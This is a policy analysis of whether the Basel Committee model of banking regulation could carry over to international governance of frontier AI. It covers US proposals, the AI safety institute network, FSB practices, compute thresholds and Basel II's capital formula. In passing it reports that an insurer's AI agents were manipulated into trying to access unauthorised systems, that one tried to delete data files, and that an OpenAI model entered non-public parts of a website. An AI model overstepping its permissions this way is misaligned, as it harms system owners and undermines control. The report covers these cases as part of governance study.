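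Within days, Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a similar plan, which the White House chief of staff was reviewing. It would create an independent regulator for frontier AI that reported to the SEC. Thomas considers the SEC an awkward choice because, despite its unmatched experience with self-regulatory organisations, it lacks the expertise and security clearances to judge whether a model could help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon. Thomas would instead build on the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI safety institute.

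Hassabis wanted the body he proposed to be operating before the end of 2026. In early September, the Washington Examiner's *Trump’s FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026) still described the administration as "reportedly considering" one. Thomas argues that Congress would have to pass a law to make membership compulsory and the rules binding. In the meantime, the president could sponsor a voluntary agreement among developers under the Defense Production Act and require the government to buy only from companies that followed the resulting standards.

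### The network of AI safety institutes

The closest thing to a Basel Committee for AI is a network of AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models and study their risks. In Seoul in May 2024, several governments agreed to create the network, and it first met in San Francisco that November. The ten initial members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China was not included, although it sits on both the Basel Committee and the FSB. In December 2025 the members renamed the network the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

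The new name fairly describes the members' joint work. In their first joint exercise, in late 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested the same Meta model to see how much differences in method affected the results. In 2025 the members extended the joint tests to AI agents, which can carry out tasks on their own. The Basel Committee did similar work in the mid-1980s, when it calculated banks' capital under several definitions. Without such comparisons, countries would struggle to agree on a minimum, because they wouldn't know whether they were measuring the same thing.

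Adan, Guest and Araujo (2024) pointed out in *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, before the network's first meeting, that it is not a standard-setting body. The network had no formal procedure for admitting members or making decisions, and they thought it was a gathering of separate bodies rather than an organisation. They hoped it could still build a consensus on what should be in a company's safety framework, which is its plan for what to do as its models become more capable. They advised against having the network decide how much risk is acceptable, because that depends more on values than on technical knowledge.

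Adan and colleagues also proposed a clearer structure for the network. Countries with established institutes would be core members with votes, and countries just starting would be associates. A small secretariat would support them, probably with permanent places for Britain and the United States. Companies could be observers in particular working groups. If the core members would not accept the Chinese government, certain Chinese researchers or organisations might join as associates or observers. The Basel Committee also began with a small group of rich countries, but those countries were home to most of the big international banks, whereas a network without China leaves out one of the two countries that matter most in frontier AI.

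Sharing test results is difficult even among allies. If British testers found that a model could break into a certain kind of computer network, Britain might not want to give the details to nine other governments. Developers often let an institute test their models voluntarily, but Adan and colleagues warned that they might be less willing to do so if other governments would see the results.

Basel standards take effect mainly because the committee's members have authority over banks, and most members of the AI network would lack similar authority over AI developers even if the network were better organised. Canada's bank supervisor, for example, can agree to a standard in Basel and then impose it on Canadian banks, but Canada's AI safety institute cannot impose standards on AI developers. The main exception is the European Union, because the European Commission's AI Office takes part in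 the network and is also responsible for enforcing the EU's rules on general-purpose AI models.

### The FSB turns to AI

The FSB studied AI's effects on the financial system in 2017 and again in 2024. The subject became more urgent in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model with advanced hacking abilities, and withheld it from general release. That June, the FSB published a consultation report on AI amid growing concern about cybersecurity in finance, which the law firm Linklaters attributed partly to Mythos.

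The report proposed 12 "sound practices" for financial firms that use AI, which FSB (2026) calls a "menu". The FSB drew on advice from financial firms and their technology suppliers. Michelle Bowman, who is also in charge of the Federal Reserve's new capital rules, chairs the FSB committee responsible for the practices. The final version, published on 15 October, has more on AI agents, documentation, transparency and outside suppliers.

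DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) lists all the practices. Four concern managing the whole firm, such as deciding who is responsible for AI and how much risk to accept. The other eight cover using particular systems, from choosing a model and checking its data to keeping humans in control and guarding against cyberattacks. In one of the FSB's case studies, a large life insurer found during testing that people could manipulate its AI agents into trying to enter systems the agents had no permission to use, and one agent tried to delete data files.

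The FSB states that the practices are not an international standard. In June it also said it had not developed them to deal with the recent risks from frontier models, although some would help firms respond. They are for companies that use AI in finance rather than those that build it. For example, a bank that wants a chatbot to answer its customers' questions should test the chatbot, make sure staff can step in, and have a plan in case the supplier's service fails. The practices don't require the developer to do anything before it releases the underlying model.

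The FSB's sound practices may still become more than a list of options. Skadden's *The FSB’s Sound Practices for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026) expects them to influence bank supervisors, who could begin asking why a bank has not followed one of them. Banks might then demand more information from their AI suppliers. A large developer with many customers outside finance could probably refuse some of these demands, so the effect on how companies build models is likely to be small.

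In a letter that the FSB published on 31 August, Andrew Bailey called for the safe release of frontier models worldwide and warned that AI "will not respect national borders". Vasques (2026) reported in *New AI models pose growing threat to the global economy, Bailey warns* that differences between countries' laws and cyber defences could therefore become a weakness in themselves. For instance, a hacker could use a model to attack a poorly protected bank in one country, and the damage could spread to banks elsewhere through the payments that banks owe one another.

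Bailey addressed the letter to the G20's finance ministers and central bank governors, few of whom have any say over when a company may release a model. The United States might become an exception if it adopts the plan its Treasury secretary helped develop. In a document published alongside the letter, the FSB promised only to look at what it could do "within its mandate and expertise" (FSB, 2026).

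The safe adoption of AI in finance will remain an important subject for the FSB in 2027, according to *FSB Chair Sets Out Work on AI & Stablecoins* (Basar, 2026). When its members met in Basel in mid-November, they also discussed the rapid growth of debt that pays for AI investment. They worried that borrowers might default if AI companies' values or revenues fell short of expectations, according to *金融安定理事会、AI投資を支える債務の急増に懸念 2027年はAI・ステーブルコインを優先* (日本時事新聞, 2026). The risk from this debt is closer to the FSB's usual work than the release of AI models is.

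### How the proposals compare

None of these proposals describes a full equivalent of the Basel Committee, in which regulators agree on a standard and then use their own powers to apply it. Many countries do not yet have a regulator with such powers over frontier AI. The American plans would create one, while the international proposals mostly do not specify who would apply the rules within each country. The table omits Hernández de Cos's remarks, which were too general to compare, and the Treasury plan, whose details are not public.

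| Body | Membership | Legal basis | Main lever | Role of industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basel Committee | Central banks and bank supervisors from 28 jurisdictions | Non-binding charter; national rules | Members' own powers, peer review and market access | Comments on drafts |
| Bremmer and Suleyman's board | Authorities from around the world | Government support; legal form left open | Removal of dangerous models | Direct contact with the board; companies sign agreements |
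| Wagman's system | The United States, China and a wider coalition such as the G20 | Shared commitments, without waiting for a treaty | Market access and rising costs | Experts on the assessment panels |
| OpenAI's global body | Leading governments, including China, under American leadership | Multilateral framework; legal form left open | Common benchmarks and shared information | Not specified |
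| Hassabis's standards body | A US organisation with a mostly independent board | Voluntary at first, then a US legal requirement | Access to the American market | Funding and a minority of board seats |
| Network of AI safety institutes | Ten initial members, without China | Informal cooperation | Joint testing | Often gives access to models voluntarily |

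## Which features could carry over to frontier AI?

An international AI body could borrow parts of the Basel Committee. Microsoft's *Global Governance* (2024), a collection of case studies of international bodies in fields from aviation to nuclear power, recommends asking which of their functions AI needs and focusing less on which body is the best analogy. Six features helped get the financial standards adopted: a common measure, members with power in their own countries, a small number of countries whose participation mattered, access to important markets, firms that wanted their rivals to face the same rules, and time to negotiate.

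### A common measure

The Basel Committee's members could bargain over a minimum capital ratio of 8% because they had agreed on how to calculate the ratio. The closest equivalent in AI is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Developers know this number, and lawmakers already use it. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a systemic risk. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), would cover developers that have used at least 10²⁶ operations on a model and spent at least $100 million on training in the past year.

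Compute is a poor guide to danger, however. Consider three invented models, each of which attacks ten simulated computer networks:

| Model | Training | Operations | Networks it breaks into |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Mostly translation and office work | 2 × 10²⁶ | 1 |
| B | Largely finding flaws in software | 2 × 10²⁶ | 8 |
| C | Smaller model that learned from B's answers | 4 × 10²⁵ | 7 |

A threshold of 10²⁶ puts A and B in the same class and excludes C, which is nearly as dangerous as B. The EU's lower threshold covers all three but still does not separate A from B.

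The 1988 capital ratio was crude too, since it treated a loan to a sound company the same as a loan to a shaky one. But capital protects a bank against losses, and other things equal, a bank with more of it is safer. Compute only measures size, so regulators can use it to decide which developers the rules should cover, much as the Basel Committee limited its accord to internationally active banks, but not as the standard those developers have to meet.

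A fixed threshold soon goes out of date, even for deciding whom to cover. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) put the improvement in algorithmic efficiency at around 400% a year. At that rate, a capability that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take about 2 × 10²⁵ a year later, a fifth of ARI's threshold. Many earlier thresholds would also have missed the first reasoning models, which owed much of their ability to further training after the main run.

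Ball would therefore regulate companies instead of models. This is closer to the Basel Committee's approach, because a capital requirement applies to a whole bank rather than each loan. ARI would keep the compute threshold but have the regulator review it on a fixed schedule and eventually adopt a definition based on what models can do.

Tests of what models can do are also the better candidate for a standard. A tester gives the model a task, such as breaking into a simulated network, and counts how often it succeeds. The result depends heavily on the tester's choices. If a model succeeds in one attempt out of five, a tester who allows one attempt per network will report a success rate of about 20%. A tester who allows ten attempts, and counts the network as breached if any succeeds, will report about 89%, because the chance of ten independent failures is 0.8¹⁰, or 11%.

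Testers also have to decide whether to leave the developer's safeguards on. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a proposal for American legislation, favours testing the systems that government agencies use with safeguards on, as deployed. That is reasonable for a service that the developer runs itself, but it would understate the danger of a model that users can download and alter.

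Governments could settle such questions by agreement, as the Basel Committee's members eventually settled what counted as capital. A harder problem is that each test covers only one danger. A model that scores low on hacking might still help someone make a pathogen, whereas the same bank capital absorbs losses on both mortgages and derivatives. The common measure therefore carries over only in part. Regulators can use compute to decide which developers to cover and can agree on tests for individual dangers, but they have no single ratio for comparing a developer in California with one in Beijing.

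### Members with power at home

Most AI safety institutes lack the power that bank supervisors often have to turn an agreed standard into a domestic rule. In the United States, one agency tests models and a different one has been stopping their release.

| Agency | Work on AI models | Power over developers |
|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Tests advanced models | Relies on developers' cooperation |
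| Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), US | Tests models and develops standards | Relies on developers' cooperation |
| US Commerce Department, which includes CAISI | Administers export controls | Has used export controls to halt a company's models |
| EU AI Office, part of the European Commission | Can examine models and demand information | Commission can order a model off the EU market and fine its developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover |
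| Cyberspace Administration of China | Reviews public AI services, with much attention to political content | Can keep a service from launching |

The EU's AI Office comes closest to a bank supervisor. But most leading developers are based outside the EU, so the office resembles a host supervisor overseeing the local branches of foreign banks.

American officials have been stopping releases on what ARI calls "unspecified criteria", so they cannot show foreign colleagues the standard behind a decision. A committee needs such a standard before it can ask other countries to match it.

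OpenAI wants Congress to make CAISI's tests compulsory for the most capable models before public release. Under its proposal, CAISI would recommend changes but could not block the release, and if CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty. A bank supervisor with equivalent powers could calculate a bank's capital ratio but could not make the bank raise more capital.

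ARI would go much further. A federal regulator would set binding minimum standards for developers' safety frameworks, and a team modelled on the Federal Reserve's permanent supervision of the largest banks would examine each developer. In an emergency, senior officials could halt a model's development or use for 72 hours, and for longer if they went to court. A regulator with those powers could commit the United States in an international committee roughly as the Fed does in Basel.

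Three US states have passed laws on frontier safety, so state officials hold some of the legal power, as they do in insurance. OpenAI wants a federal law to override state rules on frontier safety. ARI would let states set stricter rules than the federal ones, as the Basel standards allow their members to do.

Even regulators with strong legal powers don't automatically cooperate. In *How a Small Swiss City Could Help Regulators*, Bennett (2026), a former employee of the British regulator Ofcom, recommends the Basel Committee as a model for online safety regulators, many of whom already enforce national laws against the same few companies. When a scandal broke over people using xAI's chatbot Grok to undress others in pictures, these regulators seem to have coordinated little and shared no intelligence about the company. Bennett points out that most of the laws are new and that confidentiality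 rules make sharing intelligence difficult.

This feature transfers in part to AI. The EU already has a regulator that could sit on a Basel-style committee, and the United States could create one by law. Most AI safety institutes would have to take the committee's text to another ministry or to parliament.

### Few countries that matter

Twelve countries could set a useful standard in 1988 because they were home to most of the large international banks. In a chapter of the Microsoft collection, Christina Parajon Skinner notes that the FATF, the anti-money-laundering body, has had more trouble than the Basel Committee getting countries to comply. This is partly because money laundering happens in many more places than those with big international banks.

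By this reasoning, international rules should be easier to agree on for AI than for banking. American companies make the leading closed models and Chinese companies make most of the best open ones, so an agreement between the two governments would cover nearly all frontier development.

The twelve countries that agreed the 1988 Basel Accord were all American allies or neutral. China joined the Basel Committee and the Financial Stability Board only in 2009, after applying a version of the accord to its own banks for several years, so it was joining a system that already worked. An AI committee would need the two main rivals, the United States and China, to write the first standard together.

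The United States and China would also have more to lose from common rules on AI than from common rules on banking. If China makes its banks hold more capital, American banks get safer trading partners and give up nothing. A safer Chinese AI model helps Americans too, for instance if it refuses to help terrorists make a weapon. But both governments see AI as a source of military and economic power, so each will suspect that a common rule slows it down more than the other. Checking compliance is also awkward, because an inspector who tests whether a model can break into computer networks learns how good the other country's hacking tools are.

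The United States and China have nevertheless talked about AI repeatedly in 2026. In May they discussed a protocol to keep non-state actors from exploiting the most powerful models, according to *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* (Lawder, 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Beijing wanted to talk because America was ahead, and that keeping the lead was of the utmost importance. The two governments held their first AI dialogue in September, while Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails, according to *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026).

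Later that month Trump and Xi agreed to continue the dialogue and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) covers both in one of its eight points. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, noted that the summit had ended without a formal AI agreement.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. They agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The phrase could describe a Basel-style minimum, but Trump gave no details. The next day Bessent said they had also agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI. Neither side has explained how this would work, as Udinmwen (2026) pointed out in *Trump and Xi agreed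 to keep humans in charge of military AI*. The military agreement also has little bearing on how companies test and release their models.

Bessent insisted that the military understanding had nothing to do with competition. But in the same interview he called the American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). That week the Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips in foreign data centres that Chinese companies rent. The Basel Committee's members also compete, but none tries to stop another member's banks from growing.

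*The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) compares groups of countries that might write AI standards together. It suggests that like-minded countries could agree on safety thresholds, while a group that included both the United States and China would do better with procedures, such as plans for responding to incidents. A Basel-style minimum is a threshold, so the two countries would find it harder to agree on. This feature therefore transfers only in part. The number of countries is small enough, but the two that matter most trust each other far less than the twelve Basel countries did.

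### Access to markets

A foreign bank that wants a branch in New York first has to satisfy the Federal Reserve. The EU's AI Act imposes a comparable condition on any company that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. The market is valuable enough for the condition to have some effect. OpenAI says American companies have signed the EU's code of practice, which describes how developers can comply with the Act. Meta refused to sign in 2025, but it still has to obey the Act when it offers its models in Europe.

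The United States could also put strong pressure on AI developers by controlling access to its market, as Hassabis's plan would. But this pressure would have the least effect on the developers whose cooperation is hardest to get. Chinese companies publish many of their models for anyone to download, so they can reach American users without opening an office in the United States. China's market likewise gives it limited influence over OpenAI and Anthropic, because they do not offer their services there and Beijing cannot threaten to shut them out.

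Open-weight models are models whose weights, the numbers learned in training, anyone can download. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures their lag by taking the best open-weight model's score on a broad index and finding when a publicly available closed model first reached it. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, with a score of 337, a level Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The lag grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open-weight model, and Kimi was only 64 days behind when its weights were released on 4 November.

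Other estimates are somewhat longer. Epoch AI, a research group, found that the lag has averaged four months since January 2026 on its own index. Barry estimates a lag of six to seven months for cybersecurity in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Raschka also notes that companies may have reached these scores earlier with private models. Open models have clearly gained ground over a longer period. In a comparison by the research firm SemiAnalysis, they caught up with GPT-3.5 Turbo, which OpenAI released in March 2023, in July 2024. They matched GPT-4o, released in May 2024, by December 2024.

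If the United States and the EU admitted only models that refuse to help with cyberattacks, a criminal refused by the leading closed model could wait about half a year and download an open one with similar capabilities. If that model has safeguards, the criminal can often remove them with little computing power, as Ball explains, and the developer usually cannot monitor what happens on someone else's machine. Software companies can use the half year to find and repair flaws, but the market access condition would only delay the capability's arrival in the country, not prevent it.

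Risky banking can also move to countries with laxer rules. Skinner lists this problem, regulatory arbitrage, as the first that the financial bodies exist to address. But a foreign bank needs continuing access to payments and borrowing, which a regulator can cut off later, whereas nobody can recall an AI model file that thousands of people have copied.

Governments can still influence large customers. OpenAI proposes barring AI systems that have not gone through a recognised safety evaluation from government devices and sensitive government contracts. Regulators can also set rules for cloud companies that run open-weight models for paying customers. A general ban on open-weight models would be much harder to enforce and would deprive researchers and small firms of useful tools. Washington "debated a ban and declined it", according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026).

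A condition on access changes behaviour only if the other side can meet it. China's banks could eventually satisfy the Federal Reserve and open branches, but American controls on advanced chips are meant to preserve America's lead, and no safety standard that China could adopt would lift them. This limits the use of chips as a lever, even though only a few companies can make them and nobody can download one. Bessent said that China had ordered few of the chips it was still allowed to buy, as it tried to develop its own.

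Market access therefore partly carries over. It works on companies that sell closed models to businesses in the United States or Europe, but much less well on developers that give their models away.

### Firms that want equal rules

AI developers now have much the same interest in equal rules that American banks had in the 1980s, and this feature does transfer.

Suppose two developers are about to release equally good models, and each would gain customers by being first. If only one spends 30 days on outside tests, it loses a month to the other. If both have to test, the order of release stays the same. Either company might therefore accept a common rule that it would not adopt alone.

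Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have each published a blueprint for federal legislation, according to ARI. OpenAI asks for a single national framework to replace differing state laws on the same risks, and for common audit standards across jurisdictions. It expects competitive pressure on companies and countries to increase as AI speeds up the development of further AI. The state laws probably affect AI companies much as the 1983 Act affected banks, because a company that must obey some rules anyway has more reason to want one set that also applies to its rivals.

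A rule that covered only American companies would solve only part of the problem. Thirty days of testing is almost a third of the 93-day lead that Raschka found over the best Chinese open-weight model. American developers therefore have reason to want Chinese developers to face the same tests, or to argue for shorter tests themselves.

Weak rules could also satisfy the interest in equal rules, since developers are treated equally if they all skip the tests. OpenAI's proposal would leave the final decision on every release with the developer. In finance, the banks' complaint about unequal rules led to a higher minimum capital requirement only because regulators had their own reasons for wanting more capital.

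### Speed

The Basel Committee published its first proposal for Basel II in June 1999 and the final text in June 2004. In November 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimated that the length of the tasks AI can complete with a 50% success rate was doubling about every 3.6 months. METR measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person.

Sixty months at 3.6 months per doubling is 16.7 doublings. If a model could do one-hour tasks when the committee published its proposal, models would be doing tasks of about 100,000 hours, or some fifty years of full-time work, when the final text came out. This is an illustration, not a forecast, since the trend may change and nobody knows how to test a model on a fifty-year task. But the conclusion does not depend on the exact rate. Mozilla estimated a doubling time of 5.5 months for closed models from METR's data, which still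 gives almost 11 doublings in five years.

Basel II was unusually slow, and some other financial texts took much less time:

| Text | Proposal to final text | Doublings at 3.6 months | Doublings at 5.5 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| FSB practices for using AI, 2026 | About 4 months | 1.1 | 0.7 |
| FSB standard for loss-absorbing debt, 2014–15 | 12 months | 3.3 | 2.2 |
| First capital accord, 1987–88 | 18 months | 5.0 | 3.3 |
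| Basel II, 1999–2004 | 60 months | 16.7 | 10.9 |

The fastest of these is a list of suggestions that no country promised to put into law. For the others, banks had years to comply after the text was final.

Technical standards bodies also have difficulty keeping their standards up to date. The International Organization for Standardization typically revises its standards every five years, although a committee can start earlier, according to *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards*. In *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) proposed an international organisation to set AI safety standards, but they expected it to struggle to keep those standards current and doubted whether countries would have enough reason to join.

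One useful device from finance is the agreed scoring method that produces the yearly list of G-SIBs, which saves members from renegotiating each time a bank grows. An AI committee could similarly agree once on what a model must not be able to do, and leave a technical group to replace the tests as models improve. ARI's American plan would also provide faster warning by having developers report every quarter on how far they had automated their own research, and within four business days if something important changed.

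Such devices would help update a standard, but members would still have to agree on the first version and put it into law. The Basel Committee's pace is too slow for AI. If an AI committee negotiated detailed rules for five years, its tests would probably be designed for models that were no longer in use.

### More modest aims

Supporters of an AI committee can reply that it need not begin with a binding minimum. The Basel Committee started by dividing up supervisory work and exchanging information. Two comparable tasks for AI would be developing shared test methods and reporting incidents, and both need fewer of the six features:

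| Feature | Common minimum standard | Shared test methods | Incident reporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common measure | Has to exist first | The purpose of the work | Only a definition of an incident |
| Power at home | Needed to impose the standard | Needed if developers refuse access | Needed if developers stay silent |
| Countries | The United States and China | Any willing group | Two are enough to start |
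| Market access | Needed against holdouts | Not needed | Not needed |
| Firms' interest | Rivals face the same rule | One test result accepted in several countries | Warning of dangers that others have found |
| Speed | Years, on the financial record | Testers can revise the methods after each round | Officials can start with a contact list |

OpenAI suggests that the network of AI safety institutes could develop the shared methods, which governments could later use to check whether others were applying agreed safeguards. In its 2024 plan for AI standards, America's standards agency already listed shared testing practices and incident response as urgent and ready for standardisation.

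One advantage of incident reporting is that Washington and Beijing have agreed to it in principle. By mid-November, though, the two governments had not said publicly who would staff the reporting channel, what counted as an incident or how the side receiving a warning should respond, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). One danger is that a government might mistake a technical accident for an attack.

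A case from June 2026 shows why the definition matters. During an internal exercise, one of OpenAI's models entered non-public parts of a website with statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. EconoTimes reported that OpenAI had found no evidence of access to individual patients' records. A useful agreement would have to settle in advance whether, and how soon, the American government must tell Beijing if a similar accident involves a Chinese ministry's website. It would also need some way for the government to learn of the accident from the company.

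Neither task removes the fear of going first, because a developer that reports its accidents and uses the shared tests can still lose customers to one that releases sooner. Exchanging information did not solve this problem for banks either.

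## Did the banks' expertise shape the rules, and would AI companies' do the same?

Any committee that wrote AI standards would need knowledge that AI companies have and governments mostly lack. The Basel Committee had the same problem when it negotiated Basel II, its second capital accord, from 1999 to 2004. Large banks had more data and experience in measuring loan risk than their supervisors did, and the Committee let them use their own estimates to calculate how much capital they needed. When American regulators tested the new rules on 26 institutions, required capital fell by roughly a quarter or more at half of them.

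### Why the Committee turned to the banks' estimates

By the late 1990s banks had learned to get around the 1988 accord. It required €8 of capital for every €100 lent to an ordinary company, however risky the borrower was. A bank that wanted to earn more on the same capital could replace safe loans with riskier ones at higher interest rates. It could also bundle loans into securities and sell them, while promising the buyers support that left it with much of the risk. According to *From failure to failure* (Lall, 2012), a study of how the Committee came to write Basel II, capital levels had risen in the early 1990s but were starting to fall again.

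The Basel Committee had already accepted internal models in 1996, when it allowed banks to use them to calculate capital for market risk, the danger that the prices of securities or currencies will move against the bank. It did so even though its own tests had shown that different banks' models gave quite different results for the same portfolio.

Basel II extended the idea to loans. Under the standard method, risk weights depended largely on the ratings of agencies such as Moody's. Under the "foundation" method, a bank with its supervisor's approval estimated how likely each borrower was to default, and under the "advanced" method it also estimated how much it would lose if the borrower defaulted. If capital followed the real risk of each loan, a bank would gain nothing by swapping safe loans for risky ones. The Committee promised in 1999 that the new accord would at least maintain the overall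 level of capital.

### The formula

Banks could not use whatever credit model they liked. The Committee wrote the formula, and the banks supplied some of the numbers. In *An Explanatory Note on the Basel II IRB Risk Weight Functions* (2005), the Committee gave the capital requirement for a loan to a large company, as a share of the loan, in a form equivalent to this:

K = [LGD × N((G(PD) + √R × G(0.999)) / √(1 − R)) − PD × LGD] × (1 + (M − 2.5) × b) / (1 − 1.5 × b)

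| Term | Meaning | Source |
|---|---|---|
| PD | Probability that the borrower defaults within a year | The bank |
| LGD | Share of the loan that the bank loses if the borrower defaults in a downturn | The bank, under the advanced method |
| R | How closely the borrower's fortunes follow the whole economy | Committee formula: 0.24 for the safest companies, falling towards 0.12 for the riskiest |
| 0.999 | Confidence level: losses should exceed capital only once in a thousand years | The Committee |
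| N and G | The standard normal distribution and its inverse, which convert between thresholds and probabilities | Standard statistics |
| M | Remaining life of the loan in years | The loan contract, or a fixed 2.5 |
| b | Adjustment for longer loans, (0.11852 − 0.05478 × ln PD)² | The Committee |

The exact formula for R is 0.12 × w + 0.24 × (1 − w), where w = (1 − e^(−50 × PD)) / (1 − e^(−50)).

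The Committee assumed that a company defaults when its assets are worth less than it owes. PD measures how likely this is in an average year. The part of the formula inside N converts it into the probability of default in a slump so bad that a worse one should come only once in a thousand years. Multiplying this probability by LGD gives the loss in such a slump. The bank then subtracts the loss it expects in an average year, which it should cover from interest and provisions, and adjusts the result for the length of the loan.

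Suppose a bank lends €100 million to a large company for two and a half years and expects to lose 45% of the loan if the company defaults. The bank could put the probability of default at 1% or at 0.5%:

| Step | PD of 1% | PD of 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| R | 0.193 | 0.213 |
| Probability of default in the very bad year | 14.0% | 9.8% |
| Loss in that year (× 45%) | €6.31 million | €4.40 million |
| Minus the loss in an average year | €0.45 million | €0.23 million |
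| Multiplied by the adjustment for length | 1.26 | 1.33 |
| Capital required | €7.39 million | €5.57 million |

These amounts correspond to risk weights of 92.32% and 69.61% in the Basel Committee's *Illustrative IRB Risk Weights* (2019). The lower estimate cuts the bank's required capital by €1.82 million, about a quarter. The capital needed for €100 million of such loans at the higher estimate can therefore support €133 million at the lower one.

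A supervisor would struggle to prove that the lower estimate was wrong. If the bank has 200 borrowers like this one and the true probability is 1%, it should expect two defaults a year. But even if defaults are independent, there is about a 40% chance of seeing one or none. Real defaults also cluster in recessions. Daniel K. Tarullo, a law professor who later oversaw bank regulation at the Federal Reserve, pointed out to the US Senate that banks generally had less than ten years of useful data, from a period without a serious recession (*Prepared Statement of Daniel K. Tarullo*, 2005).

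The banks' figures also influenced parts of the formula that the Committee set. For mortgages, credit cards and other household loans, the Committee chose values of R that would roughly match both supervisors' records of past losses and large international banks' own estimates of the capital they needed.

### What happened to required capital

American regulators began their trial in October 2004. The Federal Reserve's *Summary Findings of the Fourth Quantitative Impact Study* (2006) gave the changes from the existing rules:

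| Type of lending | Change in required capital |
|---|---|
| Credit lines secured on homes | −74% |
| Other home mortgages | −61% |
| Companies, banks and governments | −22% |
| Credit cards | +66% |
| Total, including other risks | −12.5% |
| Total, after allowing for loan-loss reserves | −15.5% |

For the median institution, the last of these figures was −26%, and the minimum for the best-quality capital, tier 1, fell by 31%.

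The trial had serious limitations. Institutions took part on a best-efforts basis, many had unfinished systems, and a strong economy made borrowers look safe. The regulators could not tell whether the results overstated or understated the capital that the finished rules would require. But they found that much of the difference between institutions came from data and methods, and their analysis suggested that the mix of loans mattered less. The methods differed partly because Basel II gave institutions freedom in choosing their estimates.

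In November 2005 Donald Powell, who chaired the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, told the Senate Banking Committee that all the agencies considered the results unacceptable. The agencies delayed the new rules and planned to limit how far a bank's capital requirement could fall in the first three years. The Basel II text published by the BIS also set temporary floors for banks using the advanced method, at 90% of the requirement under the 1988 accord in the first year and 80% in the second. An international study in 2006 found that capital requirements would fall by 7.1% under the advanced method, but members of the Basel Committee refused to adjust the accord, as *QIS5 results show US right to worry* reported.

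The British mortgage lender Northern Rock was an early user of the new method. Its supervisor approved its models in June 2007, its risk-weighted assets fell by almost half, and in July it raised its dividend. The chief executive later explained that completing the Basel II process "meant we had surplus capital" (quoted in Lall 2009, *Why Basel II Failed and Why Any Basel III is Doomed*). That September, depositors queued to withdraw their money. The immediate problem was that Northern Rock could no longer borrow in the money markets, so its models did not cause the run. But its capital was only about 2% of its total assets, which gave lenders little reason to be patient.

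The Committee did not publish its comparison of large banks' estimates, *Regulatory consistency of risk-weighted assets in the banking book*, until 2013, nine years after the accord. The Committee found that the 32 banks largely agreed on which borrowers were riskier but disagreed on how risky they were. These disagreements could shift a bank's capital ratio by as much as two percentage points, but only at a few outliers. Across a broader sample of more than 100 banks, most of the variation in risk weights came from differences in what the banks owned.

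The 2013 results alone do not show that banks were cheating. Some banks' estimates were unusually cautious, and defaults among governments and large companies are so rare that honest analysts can easily disagree. But investors could not tell a cautious bank from an optimistic one by its ratio, and many had stopped trusting these ratios during the financial crisis.

The output floor that the Committee added in 2017 limits how much a bank can gain from a low estimate. Suppose all the bank's loans resemble the one in the example and have a standard weight of 100%. Under the Basel II formula, an estimate of 0.25% would reduce the capital for each loan to about €4 million. With the floor, the bank would still need €5.8 million per loan. Supervisors do not have to prove that the estimate is wrong, so the floor is useful when the bank knows more than they do.

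### Did the banks capture the Committee?

Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator serves the industry it regulates at the public's expense. Ranjit Lall argues that large banks captured Basel II, mainly by getting involved in the rule-making before other groups did.

In November 1997, before the Committee had announced a revision, the Institute of International Finance (IIF), a lobby for large banks, began urging it to recognise banks' own risk measurements. Regulators were sceptical. Bank of England economists saw "significant hurdles", and two Federal Reserve economists found that large American banks' rating systems were less advanced than people had assumed. The Committee's first draft, in June 1999, gave the idea a few paragraphs. In 2000 the IIF published a report supporting it, and its experts started working with the Committee's specialists. The second draft, in January 2001, set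 out the advanced method in detail.

Small American banks became involved only then, and an executive of their association told Lall that the method "was already set in stone". Regulators in India and China also complained that the draft favoured big banks in rich countries. When five large developing countries protested at a private meeting in Cape Town in 2002, the Committee's chairman, William McDonough, accused them of trying to "derail the whole process". McDonough had spent 22 years at a commercial bank in Chicago and was a friend of the IIF's managing director.

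Lall found the same pattern elsewhere in the accord. In 2001 the Committee dropped a proposed capital charge for credit derivatives after the derivatives industry objected. In 1999 it had proposed a risk weight of 20% for securities rated AAA, the top credit rating, but by 2004 the weight could be as low as 7% for banks using the advanced method. A former Committee member admitted that "in good times, it's hard to go against the banks".

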